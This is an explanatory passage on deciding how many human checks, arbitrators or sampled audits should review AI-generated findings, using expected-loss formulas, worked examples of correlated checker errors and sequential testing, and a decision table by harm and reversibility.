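| One or two people, depending on risk | About 11,500, at MASAI's rate | The AI may score a dangerous case too low |
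| Fewer checks as experience grows | About 1,500 | Later cases may differ from earlier ones |

A fixed number of checks is the easiest rule to enforce. An inspector can count log entries without understanding the AI system, and a manager can't skip the second check on a busy day by declaring a case low-risk. But the rule requires the same work for an obvious match as for a doubtful one, and people who confirm hundreds of obvious matches may start approving all of them. Requiring two people also doesn't help when both lack the necessary evidence, as Williams's arrest showed.

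Setting the number of checks by risk puts people's time where it is likely to matter, but an organization then has to find out what happens to the cases that get fewer checks. Sweden could do this because missed cancers usually cause symptoms, and doctors record them whatever score the AI gave. A company that uses AI to screen software flaws has no such record, since a real flaw that it dismisses may stay hidden for years. It would need to give a random sample of low-scoring cases the full number of checks.

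Reducing the number of human checks with experience saves the most work, and is the only one of the three approaches that leaves most cases without any human check. It therefore depends most on measuring errors well while people still check every case, and on a rule for increasing the checks again if errors appear.

A program can also combine the designs. Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, according to ACDIS. If that pattern continued after the first phase, that share of requests would still reach a physician before anyone received a drug. But the AI would choose which requests to refer, so a physician would also have to review some of the renewals that it considered safe.

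## Choosing the number and kind of checks

An organization should add a check as long as the harm it prevents outweighs its drawbacks, including the checker's time, the delay and the true findings that the checker wrongly rejects.

### The expected-loss rule

For a batch of findings, another check pays if:

F × H > R × V + N × (w + d)

- F is the number of false findings the check should stop, and H is the harm of acting on one.
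- R is the number of true findings it should wrongly reject, and V is the value of acting on one.
- N is the number of findings that go through the check, w is the cost of checking one, and d is the cost of delaying one.

V includes the harm of leaving a real problem alone. For a suspected cancer, V can be much larger than H if a false alarm leads only to another scan. Requiring a second approval before ordering the scan would then do more harm than good.

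Economists have studied the same trade-off in organizations that approve projects. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) works out how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree, by weighing the acceptance of bad projects, the rejection of good ones and the cost of evaluation.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a version for a single item, such as an amount that an AI system has read from an invoice. Let q be the probability that the item is correct, L the loss from an error, c the cost of review and r the probability that an error remains after review. Accepting the item immediately has an expected loss of (1 − q)L, and reviewing it costs c + rL on average. Review is therefore better if:

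q < 1 − r − c/L

If 2% of items are still wrong after review and each review costs 1% of the loss from an error, review is worthwhile for items that are less than 97% likely to be correct. Review is never worthwhile, however large the loss, if reviewers leave as many errors as the AI system makes.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer follows this logic when it checks figures from company accounts. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 ÷ 600). When the stated error rate was 5%, a full check saved only three minutes on average, and the reviewer checked every line 54% of the time.

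### Costs and benefits for 1,000 findings

The earlier common-cause example had 800 true findings and 200 false ones, and every checker wrongly confirmed the same 5% of the false ones. Each checker confirmed 95% of true findings and 10% of false ones. If every checker must confirm a finding, later checkers see only the findings that earlier ones confirmed.

| Checkers, all must approve | False findings acted on | True findings rejected | Total checks |
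|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 78 | 1,780 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 114 | about 2,510 |

Adding a second checker stops 9.5 more false findings but rejects 38 more true ones. Ignoring labour and delay, the second check is therefore worthwhile if the harm from acting on a false finding is more than about 4 times the benefit of acting on a true one (38 ÷ 9.5). Adding a third checker stops only 0.5 more false findings and rejects 36 more true ones, so three checks are better than two only if the harm is more than about 72 times the benefit.

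At that ratio, however, the organization shouldn't act on these findings at all. With three approvals it acts on 686 true findings and 10.0 false ones, so it loses overall once acting on a false finding does more than about 68 times as much harm as acting on a true one does good. A third check of the same kind is therefore never the best choice in this example. Below a ratio of 68, two checks are better, and above 72 the organization should drop the findings or look for a better check.

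Including the cost of labour raises the break-even points. Suppose each check, including the delay, costs a tenth of what a true finding is worth. The second checker reviews 780 findings, so the second check is now worthwhile only if acting on a false finding costs more than about 12 times the value of a true one.

### Paying for a different kind of check

Nearly all the false findings that two checkers approve are the 10 that fool everyone. Suppose the second checker uses a method, such as running the software instead of reading the report, that cuts this common-cause share from 5% to 1%. If both checkers' total error rates stay the same, the number of false findings acted on falls from 10.5 to 3.6, and the number of true ones rejected stays at 78.

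The second check is now worthwhile above a ratio of about 2.3, down from 4, and acting on the approved findings is worthwhile up to a ratio of about 199, up from 69. If acting on a false finding costs $50,000, avoiding 6.9 more of these mistakes saves about $344,000. The organization could pay up to $440 more for each of the 780 second checks and still save money.

How much two methods differ in what they catch can depend on the type of mistake. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and compared which ones various AI systems found. For two of the best systems, the correlation between the errors they found was 0.27 overall but about 0.04 for errors in citations and numbers. An organization worried about wrong numbers would gain more from using both systems than the overall figure suggests.

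A checker who can change an answer may also make it worse. Bui and Mai (2026), in *Who Should Verify?*, had two AI models review a third model's answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 786 of which were right. Working alone, each reviewer would have answered 803 correctly. One reviewer corrected 98 wrong answers but spoiled 122 right ones, leaving 762 correct, fewer than with no review. The other corrected 93 and spoiled 66, leaving 813 correct. Nobody could have chosen the better reviewer from their stand-alone accuracy.

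### How arbitration rescues true findings

Arbitration avoids most of the wrongful rejections that unanimous approval causes. Suppose two checkers review all 1,000 findings and the arbiter has the same error rates as they do.

The first two checkers disagree on 76 true findings, and the arbiter approves about 72 of these. The first two checkers both reject another two true findings. With the arbiter, the number of true findings rejected therefore falls from 78 to 5.8, but the organization acts on 11.5 false findings instead of 10.5 and pays for about 315 more checks.

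Ignoring labour costs, unanimity would be better only if preventing one false finding were worth losing about 72 true ones. As with the third check, acting on the findings would already be a mistake at that ratio. Arbitration is therefore usually the better rule, unless checks are expensive.

The calculation assumes that checkers wrongly reject different true findings. A badly written report that hides a real flaw could mislead both.

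### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how many independent votes are needed to keep the chance of a wrong majority below a target. For a target of 1%, that is three votes if each voter is wrong 5% of the time, five if 10% and 13 if 20%. But an organization doesn't have to choose the number of checks in advance, because many of those votes will turn out to be unnecessary. In the paper's simulation using image-labelling records, cancelling assignments likely to produce a minority vote removed 35% of the work and preserved more than 99.9% of the majority labels. The simulation used the original majority as its standard, so a mistake that most labellers shared would count as correct.

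Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) describes a more general approach, in which an investigator keeps collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* traces the problem to wartime work at Columbia University. In its Bayesian form, the investigator updates the odds after each observation and stops once the odds cross an upper or lower threshold.

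Suppose that an organization acts on a finding once it is at least 99% likely to be true and drops it once the probability is 5% or less. With the same checkers and independent errors, each confirmation multiplies the odds by 9.5 and each rejection divides them by 18:

- The finding starts at 4 to 1. Two confirmations raise the odds to 361 to 1 (99.7%), so the organization acts.
- If one checker confirms and one rejects, the odds are 2.1 to 1 (68%), so a third person checks.
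- If the third and fourth checkers both confirm, the odds reach about 190 to 1 (99.5%), and the organization acts.
- If the first two checkers both reject, the odds fall to about 1 to 81 (1.2%), and the organization drops the finding.

In nearly all cases, this means continuing to check until one verdict leads by two. For the 1,000 findings with the common-cause error, that rule leads people to act on 10.6 false findings and reject 2.2 true ones, using about 2,210 checks. Arbitration takes about 2,095 checks but results in more mistakes of both kinds.

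In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever answer is true. The proof assumes independent observations. The thresholds depend on costs. When observations cost more, the best rule stops sooner and makes more mistakes. In the notation used here, QuantEcon shows that a check can be worth at most H × V ÷ (H + V). If H is 10 times V, a check that costs more than 91% of a true finding's value is never worth making.

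Sequential checking can be dangerous when checkers share an error. In the common-cause example, the correct odds after two confirmations are about 69 to 1, not the 361 to 1 that independence would imply, and no number of confirmations can raise the probability to 99%. In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove that someone who wrongly assumes independence can become almost certain of a false answer by asking more reviewers with the same strong bias. Someone who allows for the bias may remain uncertain however many reviewers agree, and should switch to a check that the bias affects differently.

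The system can accept an answer, ask someone to review it, send it to an arbiter, leave it unresolved or get a fresh answer. In one simulation with a high penalty for errors, it accepted wrong answers in 4.5% of cases, compared with 15.2% for a method that assumed independence. Its total loss, which includes the cost of checks and unresolved cases, was only about 8% lower. The simulation also gave the system the exact strength of each bias, which an organization would have to estimate.

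### Sampling a large volume

When an AI system produces more findings than people can check, they can check a sample to estimate what share is true. The organization can then decide whether to act on all the findings or check each one first. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a two-stage design in which an AI model rates every item and people rate a random sample. The human ratings are then used to correct the model's average. Suppose the model rates 70% of 2,000 findings as true, and in the sample it rates 8 percentage points more findings as true than people do. The corrected estimate is 62%.

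The number of human ratings depends on how well the model predicts them. Let n* be the number that would be enough without AI, N the number of items the AI rates, and R² the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI's ratings explain. Kim's formula can be rearranged to give the number of human ratings:

n = N(1 − R²) ÷ (N/n* − R²)

If n* is 200, N is 2,000 and R² is 0.70, people need to rate only 65 items. Rating more items with AI helps little after that, since n can't fall below 200 × 0.30 = 60. If R² is 0, people still have to rate 200.

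People should check a larger share of the items where the model predicts human ratings poorly. In Kim's example, a model rates two groups of 500 items, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The best design uses 94 human ratings, 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101, so the reduction is modest. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops a related method that adjusts the human sample as items arrive.

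Kim's design treats human ratings as correct. If people and the model accept the same false findings, the design's estimate will be too high, so the sampled findings should get the best check available. An organization also needs a trial run to estimate R². If that estimate is too optimistic, the organization will check too few items.

Checking a sample of rejected findings can be more useful than adding another reviewer. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers and human experts accept 120 of them. Each reviewer is the only one to nominate 30 of the accepted papers, each pair nominates 6 that the third reviewer does not, and all three nominate 12.

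We can estimate how many good papers the reviewers missed by looking only at those that reviewer 3 did not nominate. Reviewer 2 found 36 of these, and reviewer 1 found 6 of those 36, or one in six. If reviewer 1 also found one in six of the good papers that reviewer 2 missed, the 30 that only reviewer 1 found are one-sixth of 180, so both reviewers missed the other 150. If the reviewers tend to find the same papers, the true number is higher.

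Under Chang and Zhang's assumptions, a similar fourth reviewer would add at most 30 good papers. If experts instead audited a random 192 of the 800 papers that nobody nominated, they should find at least 36 good ones and would learn roughly how many remain. The audit would take far more of the experts' time, though, because with a fourth reviewer they would need to read only that reviewer's new nominations. An organization should compare the two options before paying for either.

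### A decision table

The recommendations below are inferences from the calculations and cases in this reference, not an established standard. Harm is "low" when the harm from acting on a false finding is less than the benefit of acting on a true one. It is "moderate" when the harm is up to about 10 times the benefit, "high" up to about 100 times, and "extreme" above that.

| Example | Reversible? | Harm if false | Cost of waiting | Mechanical test? | Recommended checks |
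|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting bug reports by topic | Yes | Low | Low | No | People check a random sample |
| Installing a fix that staff can quickly undo | Yes | Moderate | High | Yes | Run the test, act, and have one person review it soon afterwards |
| Suspending a shop's listing for suspected fraud | Yes | Moderate | Low | No | One person, who sees the evidence before the AI's argument |
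| Publishing a security warning | No | Moderate | Low | Yes | Run the test on a clean system, and have one person check its assumptions |
| Arresting someone after a face match | No | High | Low | No | Two people working separately with different evidence, and a third if they disagree |
| Responding to a suspected weakness in a bank's encryption | Partly | High | High | Not yet | One check before a reversible precaution, and two different checks before replacing the system |
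| Withdrawing an encryption standard | No | Extreme | Low | Partly | New evidence from at least two separate teams, then a gradual change |

A mechanical test usually replaces a second reader of the same report, but someone still has to judge what the test shows, as with the reproducers in curl's November batch.

When both waiting and acting are risky, the organization can often split the action into parts, as with the hybrid key exchanges described earlier. Adding a second encryption method has a low H, even though replacing the whole system has a high H.

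The table covers checks of whether a finding is true. An action that one dishonest employee could abuse also needs dual control. A new AI system should start with more checks than the table recommends and lose them as its record improves, as in Utah's prescribing pilots.

### Objections

Organizations rarely know how often their checkers share an error. A paired-error audit can help them estimate the rate, but they need a better estimate only if the plausible rates lead to different choices, and the best choice may be the same across a wide range. Suppose that acting on a false finding does 15 times as much harm as acting on a true one does good. With the error rates used above and before labour costs, requiring a second approval is worthwhile whether the common-cause share is 0 or 8%, and requiring a third isn't worthwhile at any share.

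Bui and Mai use the same principle to stop an audit once no unseen evidence could change which reviewer is best. In a study of 48 reports on electricity demand, two checking procedures disagreed on five, and rechecking those five proved that the procedures were equally accurate. But both were right on only eight of the 48. An audit that is enough to choose between two procedures may therefore give little evidence of whether either is safe to rely on.

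Measurement also fails for rare disasters. To rule out an error rate above one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, an organization would need about 300,000 cases without an error. Amoei and colleagues note that even when harm occurs in 1% of cases, an auditor needs about 1,000 cases to expect to find ten examples. An average can also hide the errors that matter most, so Lonkar recommends separate limits for critical mistakes, such as a payment with the wrong sign.

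An organization that can't measure the probability of a disaster can still limit its size. If a company installs an AI-written patch on 1% of its machines first, a fault that shows up there will do about a hundredth of the damage. This doesn't work for harm that appears only after everyone has the patch, or for a single irreversible act. In those cases the organization should use a pessimistic estimate of H, and should not act if no available check could make the risk acceptable.

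There may also be too few experts to check every finding even twice. The expected-loss rule can account for this if w is set to the value of the work an expert would otherwise do. In the 1,000-finding example, a finding's first check stops 0.18 false findings on average, and its second stops only 0.012. If all the findings are equally dangerous and the organization would otherwise act on them unchecked, experts should check each one once before they check any twice. Software can run mechanical tests beforehand, and with arbitration a senior expert would review only 95 of the 1,000 findings.

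Expert review also takes longer in some fields than in others. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that full review can be worthwhile when checking takes much less time than doing the work, as in copying data fields from a document, but not when it takes nearly as long as making the decision. An organization with too few experts to check such decisions may have to accept fewer AI findings.

An attacker who knows the severity threshold for a second check can present a finding as just below it. If moderate findings get one check and severe ones get two, someone who wants a company to install a harmful patch can present it as a fix for a moderate flaw. An attacker who knows that both checkers only read the report can write it to persuade them, which raises the common-cause share for the attacker's findings.

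The company should therefore have its own staff estimate the harm of acting, and give the full set of checks to a random sample of low-risk findings. It can also keep the checkers' identities secret. *A Capture Theory of Committees* analyses committees of experts whom an interested party can bribe or otherwise influence. Adding members makes a committee harder to influence, even if they contribute no new information, and keeping the membership secret can have a similar effect. The company can still reasonably publish the general rule, because people who submit honest findings need to know what evidence to provide. It can keep the random selection and some of its tests secret.
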